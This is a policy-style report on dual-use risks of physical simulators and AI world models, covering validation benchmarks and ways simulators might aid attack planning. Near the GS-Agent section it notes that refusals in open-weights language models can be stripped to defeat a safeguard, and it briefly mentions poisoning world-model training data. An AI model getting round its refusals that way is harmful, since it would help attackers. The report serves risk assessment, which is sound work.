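# Simulators of dangerous physical events: dual-use risks and access controls

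## What physical simulators are and why access to them is debated

A physical simulator is software that predicts how a physical situation changes over time and in response to actions. Engineers use simulators to study events they can't stage as experiments, such as dam failures, power grid failures and building collapses. Emergency planners use the results to decide where to send people, pumps and ambulances. But predictions of damage also interest people who want to cause it, so public agencies and, more recently, AI developers have had to decide who may run these simulators and who may see their output.

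Dam failure is a simple case. An engineer gives a flood model the shape of a valley, the volume of water behind the dam and an assumed failure, and the model forecasts where the water will go, how deep it will be and when it will arrive. Engineers call the resulting map an inundation map. Paul reports in *Full transparency* (2024) that dam-safety staff at the US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns more than 700 dams, bring these maps to tabletop exercises with local emergency managers. A city can use such a map to work out whom to evacuate, but an attacker could use it to work out where a breach would do the most harm.

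American agencies differ on whether to make these maps public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates about 1,800 power-producing dams, says the maps "could be useful to a person planning an attack" and requires recipients to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's report on federal policies shielding information*. The Army Corps of Engineers began posting maps of its own dams online in late 2021, after deciding that the benefit to the public would outweigh any harm from misuse.

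### Kinds of simulator

A physics-based simulator computes outcomes from written equations and measured properties. A typical example is HEC-RAS, the US Army Corps of Engineers' river model. *New Software Signals Shift in the Future of Hydraulic Modeling*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, lists floodplain mapping, water quality and dam breaches among its uses. A two-dimensional model of this kind divides the river and its surroundings into small cells. At each short time step, it uses the conservation of mass and momentum to calculate how much water crosses the boundaries between neighbouring cells, then updates the depth in every cell. If the forecast is wrong, an engineer can look for a specific cause, such as an old terrain survey, a bad estimate of the riverbed's roughness, or an unrealistic assumption about how the dam fails.

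A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real site or system, kept up to date with its data. HEC-RAS can model any river, given the measurements, whereas the twin of a water-treatment plant describes only that plant. Building one is slow, specialist work, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues point out in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). AI agents have begun to do some of the work of running digital twins. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that monitor a simulated process, propose new parameter settings, try them and observe the results. The method works only as well as the simulation represents the real process.

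Pilots, surgeons and soldiers practise in training simulators. A training simulator is good if the skills learned in it carry over to the real task, which can happen even when its physics is crude. For example, a flight trainer that gets the order of an emergency checklist right is useful even if its physics is too inaccurate for designing a wing.

World models are AI systems that have learned from data to predict how an environment changes in response to actions. Bariach writes in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* that developers encode physical principles in a traditional simulation, while a world model picks up patterns. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's Genie systems, which turn a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the newest this October in *Genie 4* (2026). It is a preview that only selected testers can use, according to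 Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*.

These kinds of simulator can be combined. A digital twin often contains a physics-based code, and a language model can now serve as the interface to such a code. *AQUAH* (2025) presents an AI agent that takes a request in ordinary language, collects terrain and river-gauge data, estimates the parameters, runs an established hydrology code and writes the report, "requiring neither domain expertise nor coding". Its developers checked it against gauges in a Maine river basin, which tested river flow but not dam failure. Even so, the agent opens the code to people who lack the skill to set up a run. For decades, the need for that skill kept most people from using these programs, even when the licence allowed it.

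### How a world model works

The idea is older than the technology. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. The version that shaped current AI came in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a program could learn a task entirely inside a simulation that a neural network had generated, a result that Zidan, Pan and colleagues recount in their survey *World Models* (2026). Most designs since then share one loop:

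1. The model receives an observation, such as a camera image, and combines it with what came before into an internal summary of the situation, called the state.
2. A user, a robot or another program supplies an action: turn left, close the gripper, open the valve.
3. The model predicts the next state and, in many designs, the next image.
4. That prediction joins the history, the next action arrives, and the model predicts again.

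A chain of such predictions is a rollout. Zidan and colleagues write the model as a probability distribution. Leaving out a term for reward, which matters mainly when someone trains an agent, it is

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $o_t$ the observation, $a_t$ the action, and $\theta$ the model's learned parameters. Given the current state and an action, the model estimates how likely each possible next state is and what a camera would see.

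*BWM* (2026), a world model for robot arms, follows the loop closely. It takes the first image from the robot's camera, a short run of recent images, and a batch of commands that specify where the gripper should go. It then predicts the images the camera would record if the robot carried out those commands. To look further ahead, it uses its predicted images as recent history and takes the next batch of commands. The purpose is to predict the results without having to move the robot. *False Prophets* (2026) likewise describes world model rollouts in general as a substitute for direct interaction with the environment.

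Feeding predictions back in has a cost. Each step starts from the errors of the step before, so early mistakes carry through everything that follows, as *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) explains. Suppose that each prediction adds a fresh error of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the model multiplies whatever error it starts with by at most $L$. After $n$ steps the total error can be as large as

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

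As an invented example, if each step misplaces an object by one centimetre and $L$ is exactly 1, thirty steps can misplace it by up to 30 centimetres. If $L$ is 1.1, the limit is about 1.6 metres. Genie 3, the 2025 predecessor of Genie 4, ran at 24 frames a second, or 1,440 frames a minute (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). A flood code also computes each step from its own previous output and accumulates error, but it has conservation laws written into it, so it should not create water that was never behind the dam. A learned model offers no such assurance unless its developers build one in.

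The model's formula takes a situation and an action as inputs, but not the user's reason for the action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents this as an advantage, noting that developers can reuse one trained model with different objectives and planning strategies, which is useful in robotics. But a developer who wants to tell a rescue rehearsal from an attack rehearsal has to look outside the model, at who is asking, what they ask for and what they do next.

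### Renderers, simulators and planners

"World model" is used loosely, both for programs that draw attractive but physically impossible flames and for programs that calculate combustion. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, published in June 2026 by World Labs, the company co-founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, proposes classifying them by output. A renderer outputs images for people to look at. A simulator outputs state (shapes, positions, velocities and material properties) in a form that other programs can compute on. A planner outputs actions. Engineers use "simulator" more broadly than World Labs does, so "state simulator" is a safer name for that category.

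World Labs calls this category the most consequential of the three, but it has a commercial interest in that ranking because it places its own product, Marble, there. The division is still useful for judging a tool because it separates convincing pictures from predictions. World Labs writes that a renderer "produces what a viewer would see, not what is." For example, one program might depict a warehouse fire with smoke and collapsing beams realistic enough for a film, while another gives the temperature of each beam minute by minute and estimates when the roof will fail. A fire chief could plan only with the second program, and only if someone had checked its accuracy.

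A system can look very realistic and still predict physical events poorly. *WMEval* (2026) compared interactive world models with physical simulations and found that Google's Project Genie kept its starting scene in 96.5% of frames, but the sun directions implied by different objects in the scene disagreed by about 66 degrees, an error a viewer might never notice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separate checks for smooth video, for a layout that stays the same from every camera position, for objects that keep their identity, and for changes that follow consistent rules when somebody intervenes. Only the last check comes close to testing what engineers mean by prediction. A renderer that predicts poorly can still do harm, since some misuse requires only a realistic appearance. *GS-Agent* (2026), which describes a scene-building system, lists deceptive content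 first among the system's dangers.

Turning a predictive model into a planner takes little extra work. In the usual method, which *Fast LeWorldModel* describes, a program proposes many sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, scores the end states by how close they come to a goal, keeps the best sequences and tries variations on them. Anyone who can query a predictive model often enough can build this search around it, and the search will be as good as the model's predictions. It will also turn up plans that rely on the model's mistakes, because a sequence that succeeds only through faulty physics scores just as well as a real solution.

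The categories are already beginning to overlap. Marble produces both a visual scene and the collision surfaces that a physics engine needs, so it belongs to two of them. Zhang and colleagues, including Li, conclude that rules tied to a category will soon be out of date and that safeguards should be based on use instead. A reviewer should therefore classify each output of a product separately, whatever the product is called. This means checking whether a file is a picture, a description of state or a recommended action, and whether anyone has tested it for the use in question.

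### The tool, the site data and the results

People who argue about access to "the model" often mean different things by it: the tool, the site data or the results. The tool is the software. The site data describe one real place, such as its terrain, the dimensions of a dam or the layout of a plant. The results are the stored output of a run, such as a map or a table of arrival times. An owner can control each separately, as the Corps has done for dams.

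The tool is open. Anyone outside the Corps can download HEC-RAS free of charge, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers states on its download page. The rules for the rest were tighter. A circular that applied from 2013 to 2015, the Corps' *Use and Dissemination of Dam and Levee Inundation Map Data* (2013), separated four categories:

- fixed images of a flood map;
- editable map files, which a user can load into mapping software and combine with other layers;
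- the supporting data behind the model;
- data that belong to other agencies, such as lists of critical infrastructure.

Federal agencies, local emergency services and the owners of neighbouring dams could receive the first three, though the Corps gave out supporting data only on request. The general public could normally receive no more than the fixed image, with the restricted infrastructure data removed. A property owner could ask in writing for the depth and timing of flooding on a single plot. In a declared flood emergency, the Corps' divisions could release the editable files to everyone.

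The circular has lapsed and the Corps' policy has changed, but the separation still helps identify controls that accomplish little. Withholding a map does not stop someone with the skill to make one using the free software and a public terrain survey. Maps that are already online remain available even if the software is restricted. Site data can be the hardest part to replace, particularly when they include measurements that only the owner can take. In those cases, restricting the data may be more effective than restricting the code.

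World models blur this separation. Their parameters encode the places that appeared in the training video, and deleting a place from a trained model is much harder than deleting a layer from a map. Users may also supply the site data themselves. Bariach gives the example of a person who supplies a photograph of a living room and receives an environment to walk around in. A developer who has never held data on a sensitive building may still run a service that accepts pictures of it.

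### What the dispute is about

A dual-use technology can be used both for legitimate purposes and to cause harm. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), which is about simulated societies rather than physical events, traces concern about dual use to nuclear and life-science research, long before language models. The term also covers kitchen knives and road maps, so the label alone is of little help in deciding whether to restrict access. Zhang and colleagues give the more relevant example of a model that can guide aid through a disaster zone but can also guide a weapon through the same streets.

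Validation means checking a simulator's predictions against measurements of the real thing, for a stated use. A flood model that always overestimates flooding may be good enough for drawing evacuation zones, because the error only adds a few streets to the zone. The same model would be a poor basis for setting insurance premiums, because people would overpay. Calling a model "validated" is therefore incomplete without naming the use, and a model that serves defenders well may or may not be accurate enough for an attacker's purposes.

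Added risk, also called marginal risk, is the harm a tool makes possible beyond what other available tools and information already allow. It is a difference between two situations:

$$\text{added risk} = \text{expected harm with access} - \text{expected harm without it}$$

The second term includes everything an attacker could still do with free software, published maps and a visit to the site. A frightening simulator may therefore add little risk if attackers can download an equivalent for free. The added risk can be large even for a dull simulator if it supplies the one thing an attacker lacked.

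The stated fears about newer systems are mostly about what might become possible. *GS-Agent* says that accurate simulation could "theoretically" help someone plan an attack on physical security. Amy Zegart, a political scientist and a co-author of the Stanford brief, worries in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) that states with fewer resources and non-state groups could test weapons and tactics in synthetic environments. Bariach warns against giving the risks too much weight and expects that the benefits of world models may far outweigh them. Attacks on world models themselves are a separate problem with different remedies. In these attacks, someone poisons the training data or alters the inputs so that a robot or vehicle misjudges its surroundings.

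People disagree about whether letting more people run a simulator or see its data and results would help attackers enough to justify what engineers, planners and residents would lose if access were restricted. Some of the disagreement is factual, about how accurate the predictions are and what attackers can already find out, and some is about how much definite benefit a society should give up to prevent an uncertain harm.

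A reviewer does best to start by testing what the simulator predicts correctly, and for which uses, since a tool that cannot predict an event offers little help in rehearsing it. The next step is to trace how a person might go from the simulator's output to a real attack, and which other skills, materials and information that person would still need. The reviewer can then estimate the added risk, and after that check which laws apply and how agencies have treated similar tools and data. Only after these steps does the reviewer have enough information to weigh the arguments for openness and restriction and choose an access scheme, which is the set of rules on who may use the tool, which version, with which data and under what monitoring. The result may be one rule for the software and a stricter one for the site data.

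## Testing how far a simulator's predictions hold in reality

A simulator that gets an event wrong misleads anyone who relies on it. A planner may send evacuees down a road that floods, and an attacker may spend months preparing something that fails. Zhang and colleagues describe a military version of the attacker's mistake, which they call "false readiness": a synthetic environment makes a plan look more prepared than it is. A reviewer therefore tests accuracy first, but a poor result does not prove that the simulator is safe. An attack planned on bad predictions can still hurt people, and some uses need only a rough comparison between options.

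### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model its designers chose. Someone verifying a flood code can run it on an idealised case with an exact solution, such as water released all at once onto a flat, frictionless bed. They can also shrink the grid cells and see whether the answer converges at the theoretical rate. A program can pass every such test and still be wrong about a real river, because its equations leave something out or its terrain survey is old.

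The US Department of Defense and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers both define validation as determining the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world for its intended use. An engineer picks a quantity that matters for that use, such as the time at which floodwater reaches a hospital, and decides in advance how much error is acceptable. The engineer then runs the model on a real event and compares its prediction with measurements from that event. These must be measurements that nobody used to tune the model, or the test only shows that the tuning worked. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds this fault in several earlier tests of physics engines, the programs that compute how objects move and collide.

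Accreditation is an official decision that a simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. It is mainly a defence practice, but its paperwork can help any access reviewer because it records which uses somebody has tested.

Simulations of dangerous events are hard to validate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that true validation requires real-world deployment, but concedes that physical trials gain realism while losing some experimental rigour. A robotics laboratory can run such trials every day, but nobody can breach a large dam to check a flood map. Engineers instead use partial evidence from water-channel experiments, gauge records of past floods, beams loaded until they break, and reports on old accidents. They rely on equations to connect this evidence, and those connections are usually the least tested part. It therefore helps to ask how much the simulated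 event differs from the most similar one that anybody has measured.

### Error over a long run

Accumulating error limits how long a prediction stays usable. Suppose, to invent a case, that a user can tolerate an error of 50 centimetres in an object's position and that each step of the rollout adds up to one centimetre. If old errors carry through unchanged ($L = 1$), the prediction is good for 50 steps. If each step also enlarges the existing error by a tenth ($L = 1.1$), the largest possible error after $n$ steps is

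$$10\,(1.1^n - 1)\ \text{centimetres}$$

which passes the limit on the nineteenth step. A better model, with half the error per step, helps much less in the second case:

| Growth of old errors | Usable steps at 1 cm per step | Usable steps at 0.5 cm per step |
|---|---|---|
| None ($L = 1$) | 50 | 100 |
| 10% per step ($L = 1.1$) | 18 | 25 |

These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel out. But some events, such as a crowd jamming at a narrow exit or a floor collapsing onto the one below, magnify small differences. For these events, large gains in short-term accuracy may only slightly extend how far ahead a simulator can predict reliably, so a good score on short clips is weak evidence that a long simulation will be accurate.

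The drop can be large in driving simulators. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran an existing driving program in world models that generate road scenes, to test the models. In the open-loop test, the program proposed manoeuvres from the generated video, but its choices did not change what it saw next. Its scores, which combined safety, progress and comfort over a short period, ranged from 71% to 79%. In the closed-loop test, its choices did change what it saw next, as they would on a road, and it completed only 7% to 14% of its routes before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time.

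The driving program may have caused some of those failures, and newer world models may do better than these, which date from 2023 to 2025. But human judges also rated the generated videos poorly, giving them averages of 2 to 3 out of 10 on scales that included realism and physical plausibility. Anyone shown a simulator's accuracy figures needs to know which kind of test produced them, because any rehearsal is a closed loop.

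### What Genie 3 and Genie 4 cannot do

Google has widened access to Genie 4 since October. Google DeepMind's page for the model now lists it as available to eligible AI Ultra subscribers and through an API, so its limits matter to more than a few testers.

Accounts differ on how long a scene lasts. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, but Google lists continuous interaction of "around a minute" among its limitations. For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed a few minutes of interaction and a visual memory of about one minute, so a user who turned back within that time would find the place much as before. The reported doubling fits the memory figure better than the session length, so Genie 4 may have a longer visual memory but shorter sessions. A flood that takes six hours to reach a town would far exceed any of these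 limits.

Within that time, the scene can still change by itself. According to Google DeepMind's list of limitations, visual details can drift and objects may not stay as they were. These changes become more noticeable as a run goes on, as the user moves around, and after several complicated edits.

Neither system can reproduce real places accurately. Google's pages on the two systems say only that the accuracy is not "perfect", and neither page gives an error in metres, so a reader cannot tell whether to expect a misplaced lamp post or a missing street. This matters little for film-making but is a serious flaw for rehearsal at a particular site, because the doors and walls in the generated scene may be invented. Interaction between several independent agents is also an open research problem for both systems, so a generated crowd cannot be taken as a forecast of how a real crowd would move.

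Genie 4's scenes are also hard to read as predictions because, according to Gangwar, a Gemini model breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as it develops and keeps those steps on track. A user who asks for a collapsing bridge will therefore probably see one collapse, whatever load a real bridge of that kind could bear. An engineering simulation code instead calculates whether the bridge would collapse under a load the user supplies.

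### Measuring physical realism

Lists of a simulator's limitations give little idea of how large its errors are. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can give a better idea, but generated video is hard to measure because the scene isn't real and there is no known scale for converting pixels to metres.

*Principia* (2026) gets round this by testing relations between quantities instead of absolute values, using more than 500 real-world scenes that cover eight physical principles. It describes an earlier test with falling objects that shows the idea. An object dropped from height $h$ lands after a time $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. For two heights, then,

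$$\frac{t_1}{t_2} = \sqrt{\frac{h_1}{h_2}}$$

Comparing the fall times of two objects in a video can test its physics without knowing the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture. An object dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land. If it takes three times as long, the motion is wrong, even if the video looks realistic.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) covers more of physics, with 40 controlled tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. Each task supplies a starting image and a prompt. The evaluator checks that the relevant quantity is visible in the resulting video, then measures it against preset criteria. Eight models produced 1,280 videos in total, and the best model scored 57.76 out of 100. Results varied considerably between tasks, so a reviewer concerned with one event would learn more from the score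 on the most similar task than from the average.

*WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 world models on 300 robotics tasks and collected more than 12,000 human scores with explanations. The models were persistently weak on contact causality (roughly, what pushes what) and support dynamics (what holds what up). These faults are minor in a video of a gripper and a cup, but they make a model a poor guide to building collapse, which depends on how the parts support one another and how they make contact as they fall.

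*GAUGE* is the most useful of the new benchmarks for comparing physics engines with world models, because it tests both against the same experiments. Wang, Feng and colleagues used a motion-capture system accurate to the millimetre to record about 1,560 trials of simple experiments with bouncing balls, sliding blocks, pendulums, rope, fabric and foam. They also measured the objects' friction, stiffness and other properties, so that a simulator could start from the right values.

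They rebuilt 14 of the 22 types of experiment in three physics engines (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton) and left all other settings at their defaults. One of their measures is the root-mean-square error,

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert g_{\text{sim}}(t) - \bar g_{\text{real}}(t)\right\rVert^2}$$

where $g_{\text{sim}}(t)$ is the simulated position or shape at time step $t$, $\bar g_{\text{real}}(t)$ is the average over repeated real trials, and $T$ is the number of steps. They also report how far individual real trials stray from their own average. That spread is the yardstick an engineer wants, since no two real trials are identical and it makes little sense to demand that a simulator match reality more closely than reality matches itself.

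None of the three engines matched reality in every case. The largest discrepancies came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and solid objects that change shape. An expert might have got more accurate results by adjusting the settings, but many users never change the defaults.

Wang, Feng and colleagues also tested six video models, using five experiments with rigid objects. They left out soft objects because current world models struggle with them. Some of the videos showed motion of the right mathematical form but with the wrong acceleration, momentum transfer or swing timing, which a viewer might not notice. If a simulated object fell according to the right law but with gravity 10% too weak, for example, its position would be wrong by about half a metre after one second, 2 metres after two and 4.4 metres after three, because the error grows with the square of the time.

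In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues concluded that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. *GAUGE*, *Principia*, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* and *WorldPhy* all came later and partly address the problem. All four test physical behaviour, and two measure it directly. But the conclusion still holds, because none of them tests a river valley, a whole building or a power grid, and *GAUGE* leaves out fluids altogether. They also set no pass mark, so a score of 57.76 doesn't help an incident commander decide whether to trust a forecast of which roads will stay open.

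Zhang and colleagues want both the evaluator and whoever chooses the test conditions to be independent. In their example, a public agency buys a self-driving shuttle. The most useful simulator of the shuttle is often the vendor's own, because it depends on private details of the sensors and known faults. The agency may then be unable to tell a robust vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the vendor picked. Access reviews are further complicated because a developer has a reason to advertise accuracy to customers and to stress inaccuracy to anyone worried about misuse. A reviewer should therefore ask for the figures that customers get.

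### Where learned simulators match reality

The best evidence that a world model can predict real outcomes comes from experiments with robot arms on tabletops. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and testing one properly takes hundreds of trials on real machines. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to predict the results of such trials using the company's video generator, Veo 2, which they trained further on robot data. Given a view of the scene and a planned series of arm positions, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would see.

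The team ran eight versions of a policy inside this simulator on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials with real robots.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. The measure of ranking error was

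$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Reversing two policies that perform almost equally well costs little, and reversing a good one and a bad one costs a lot. The same formula can compare test conditions instead of policies. When the team took its best policy and changed the background, added distracting objects or swapped in unfamiliar ones, the ranking error was 0.06. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. That is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of conditions, and a correlation over so few points can look strong by luck.

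The simulator also predicted lower success rates than the real ones. It was therefore good for choosing the better of two policies but poor at estimating how often either would work. A safety engineer usually needs the actual rate, but someone comparing several plans may only need to know which is best, so a reviewer should not dismiss a tool just because its predicted rates are inaccurate.

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing the scissors. When the team set up the same scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same way. But the simulator also produced unrealistic events. In one run, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The simulator still handled contact with small objects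 poorly, and the team lists consistent runs of a minute or more as a future milestone.

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model used to make training data for robots. The model, called 3D World Simulator, predicts signals from touch sensors as well as points in space, which keep the views from different cameras consistent. The team recorded about two hours of a two-armed robot on each of six tasks, including folding cloth, threading rope and inserting a marker. Training each of the model's two parts took about 16 hours on a single graphics card. Policies trained only on the generated data performed comparably to policies trained on real data. Over 200 steps, the model's predicted shapes were on average about a quarter closer to the measured shapes than the best rival's were.

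The policies were trained without real recordings, but the world model that generated their training data had learned from real ones. The method therefore gets more training out of a small amount of real data, but only in the region those data cover. Wang, Chou and colleagues assume that all the complicated interactions happen inside a workspace they mark out by hand, and that anything outside it stays still or moves in ways a simple formula can describe. They warn that if a user of the online demonstration moves the arms somewhere the training data don't cover, "the cloth will look strange."

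Testing a machine in the same world model used to train it can hide the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that understates how easily tyres skid in rain. Engineers who use it for training could end up with a car that takes wet roads at unsafe speeds, and a test in the same model would not reveal the problem. Wang, Chou and colleagues guarded against this by running their policies on the physical robot. For the same reason, an agent's success in the developer's own simulation of a disaster is weak evidence that it would succeed in a real one until somebody has compared the simulation with measurements from outside it.

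The sim-to-real gap is, in practice, the difference between what an agent trained on and what it meets in use. Zhang and colleagues list sensor noise, lighting, weather, wear and unexpected human behaviour among its causes. In the robot studies the gap was small because the real and simulated settings were nearly the same: the same kind of arm, a table, known cameras and a few seconds of movement. These studies are good evidence about tasks involving towels and grapes, but their results don't apply to vehicles in a street.

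### Which predictions to rely on

The table is current as of December 2026. It assumes that the user of a physics-based simulator is competent and has good site data.

| Prediction | Physics-based simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of a real place | As accurate as the survey the user supplies | Convincing but unreliable, except in a small workspace that cameras cover |
| Motion | Good for floods on well-measured rivers; better for simple movement than for impacts, cloth and soft solids | Able to rank robot policies on short tabletop tasks; elsewhere often wrong about speed and timing |
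| Material failure | Usable for parts that somebody has tested until they broke; uncertain for a whole structure | No good evidence of reliability |
| Whole-system cascades | Useful for comparing scenarios; poor at forecasting one particular outcome | No good evidence of reliability |

The judgements about physics-based simulators rest mostly on engineering practice, because *GAUGE* tested only small objects in a laboratory. Flood simulators predict well because rivers have gauges and the same river floods repeatedly, so engineers have many chances to find their mistakes. That record covers how water moves, but predictions of how a dam breaks open are much less certain, and engineers often enter the opening as an assumption.

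Material failure is harder to predict because it can start at a bad weld or a patch of corrosion that isn't in the drawings. Breaking a hundred beams in a laboratory shows how such beams behave on average, but it may not show how a particular building with old and altered parts will fail. Engineers can often identify the most important column more confidently than they can predict where the debris will land.

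Cascading failures depend on human decisions and automatic protection as well as physics. A blackout forecast depends on the state of the grid at that hour, the settings of thousands of protective devices and what the operators do next. A simulation that leaves these out can still produce a neat map of failures, and engineers criticized a published model of the US power grid for this kind of omission.

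For world models, "no good evidence" means that nobody has yet shown they can predict these events reliably, which is a weaker claim than saying they have been shown to fail. This judgement applies only to world models used alone. If an AI agent runs a physics-based simulation code, its predictions have the accuracy and errors of that code.

A blind forecast of a real event would do most to change the entries for world models. Another high score on short videos of single objects would not be enough. Before a planned demolition, a developer could commit to a prediction of how the building will fall, and an independent team could measure the result. If the errors stayed within a tolerance set in advance, over several buildings absent from the training data, reviewers would have to treat that model as a working predictor of collapse. For cascades, the nearest equivalent is to reproduce the order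 and timing of several past blackouts that the developers had not used for training or tuning.

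## Tracing how a simulator could help someone plan an attack

How accurate a simulator must be depends on what an attacker wants from it. An attacker needs good physics to predict whether a wall would collapse, but only a correct floor plan to memorise the way to a door. A reviewer therefore has to decide which kind of help to assess before using test results to judge whether a simulator could provide it.

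Researchers and policy analysts have proposed five ways a simulator could help someone plan an attack. In the table, "conjecture" means that a proposal is plausible but not supported by any of the cases described below. Police and intelligence services may know of other cases.

| Possible help | Simulator needed | What it would replace | Use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among targets | One that puts sites in the right order by damage, even if its figures are off | Judgement and public information | Conjecture |
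| Learning a place without visiting | An accurate copy of the layout, with little or no physics | Visits, photographs and maps | Reported for Hamas before October 2023 |
| Practising a skill | A training simulator that teaches the right responses | Real equipment and mock-ups | Documented for the September 11 pilots |
| Predicting consequences | A validated simulator with good site data | Physical tests and engineering expertise | Conjecture |
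| Training an autonomous machine | A simulator realistic enough for the machine's skills to carry over | Trial runs with the real machine | Conjecture |

Predicting the consequences of an attack with a simulator is much harder than using one to choose among targets. Google DeepMind's robot simulator ranked policies correctly while underestimating how often they succeeded, and a tool with the same weakness could still help someone choose a target. To predict consequences, the attacker would need a sound program, correct data about the site and enough skill to recognise a bad result.

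A simulator can also help someone prepare for an attack without being noticed. A person who studies a building on a screen doesn't appear on its cameras, and neighbours don't see a rehearsal in a headset. This could matter even if the simulator teaches nothing that a visit wouldn't.

### Published warnings

In 2022, Joel Elson, Austin Doctor and Sam Hunter, researchers at a counterterrorism centre in Omaha, warned that extremists could rehearse attacks in virtual reality. They wrote in The Conversation's *The metaverse offers a future full of potential* that extremist leaders could make virtual copies of "any physical building" and "walk members through routes leading to key objectives". Augmented reality, which overlays digital objects on what the wearer sees, could then guide the same people during the attack.

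In this scenario, the leaders would first need "sufficient reconnaissance and information gathering", so somebody would still have to study the building. Everyone else could then use the virtual copy to learn what one scout had found, which would help a large group more than a person acting alone. Input's *No, the metaverse won't be a radical new breeding ground for extremism* called the article's conclusion "pretty alarmist" and disputed that virtual worlds would give extremists new ways to organise.

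Bariach asks how developers could stop AI agents from teaching themselves dangerous knowledge. By practising in a world model, an agent might infer "how materials deform under stress or how projectiles behave in the wind". Augmented reality software could also take the place of an instructor, guiding a person through dangerous actions without the advances in robot dexterity that weaponised robots might need.

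A developer probably can't do much about the first of these worries. How metal bends under load is ordinary mechanics, and a robot needs that information to put up scaffolding. Removing it would spoil the model for builders, and an attacker could find the same facts in a textbook. A developer can do more about the worry over guided actions, because a user's requests to the service show what the user is trying to do.

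In one sentence of an appendix, *GS-Agent* warns about malicious planning and gives "simulating vulnerabilities in physical security infrastructure" as an example. The paper reports no attempt to do this and no test of whether its system could. The system does show how much of a simulation's setup a language model can take over.

### When a language model sets up the simulation

Many doubts about world models concern the physics they have learned. GS-Agent avoids this problem by using Genesis, a conventional physics engine. A language model does the work that a trained user would otherwise do.

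The user types a description of a scene. A manager agent breaks it into tasks, chooses settings such as the length of each time step, and checks the results. An entity agent finds or generates 3D objects, places them, assigns their material properties and sets them in motion. A render agent handles the lights and cameras. The agents write code, run it, examine the resulting images and numbers, and revise the scene until it passes their checks or they reach the step limit.

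In one run, a bathtub from a library of 3D objects leaked at the corners. The agents noticed the leak, patched the corners with solid pieces and ran the scene again to confirm the repair. Simulation has been a specialist's job in large part because it requires finding and fixing faults like this.

The team measured physical consistency on 24 scenes by checking whether quantities that should stay constant, such as the acceleration of a falling object, did so. GS-Agent scored 0.83, where higher is better, while a general-purpose coding agent scored 0.44, or 0.57 when it could also inspect its own videos. The team attributes much of the difference to the structured commands it built for the agents, because a physics engine's usual controls are designed for human experts. Combining the three agents into one lowered GS-Agent's score to 0.42.

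Those results used GPT-5, and stronger models now exist. The team also tried Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.81, and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weights model, which scored 0.62. The Qwen result matters most for access because one proposed safeguard relies on the underlying language model refusing malicious requests, and anyone who runs an open-weights model can alter it to remove the refusals. The team also proposes watermarks in the code and images, which could expose a fake video but wouldn't hinder someone who keeps a simulation private.

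None of these scores shows that GS-Agent can predict a real event. If every object in a scene fell steadily at half the Earth's gravity, the scene would still score well because the acceleration would be constant, though wrong. The agents also choose material properties using common sense, then adjust the values until the simulated object deforms as expected. That is a sensible way to make a film of a jelly being sliced, but an engineer would measure a beam's material properties to find out whether it would hold.

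The agents also make mistakes that an experienced user might notice but that beginners, who gain the most from typing requests in plain language, are the least likely to catch. Sometimes the agents accepted that a video matched their plan without examining it critically. In other runs they misidentified the cause of a problem, and might keep changing an object's friction when its starting speed was wrong.

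AQUAH, the river-modelling agent, is closer to the kind of risk that should concern reviewers, because it runs an established simulation code on real data. Even if agents learn to do this reliably with other codes, unskilled users will still need data about the site and a way to check the results. The site's owner can often control that data.

### The September 11 pilots

The clearest record of attackers using simulators is the 2004 final report of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry. It describes their use of computer games and professional flight simulators, which had very different results.

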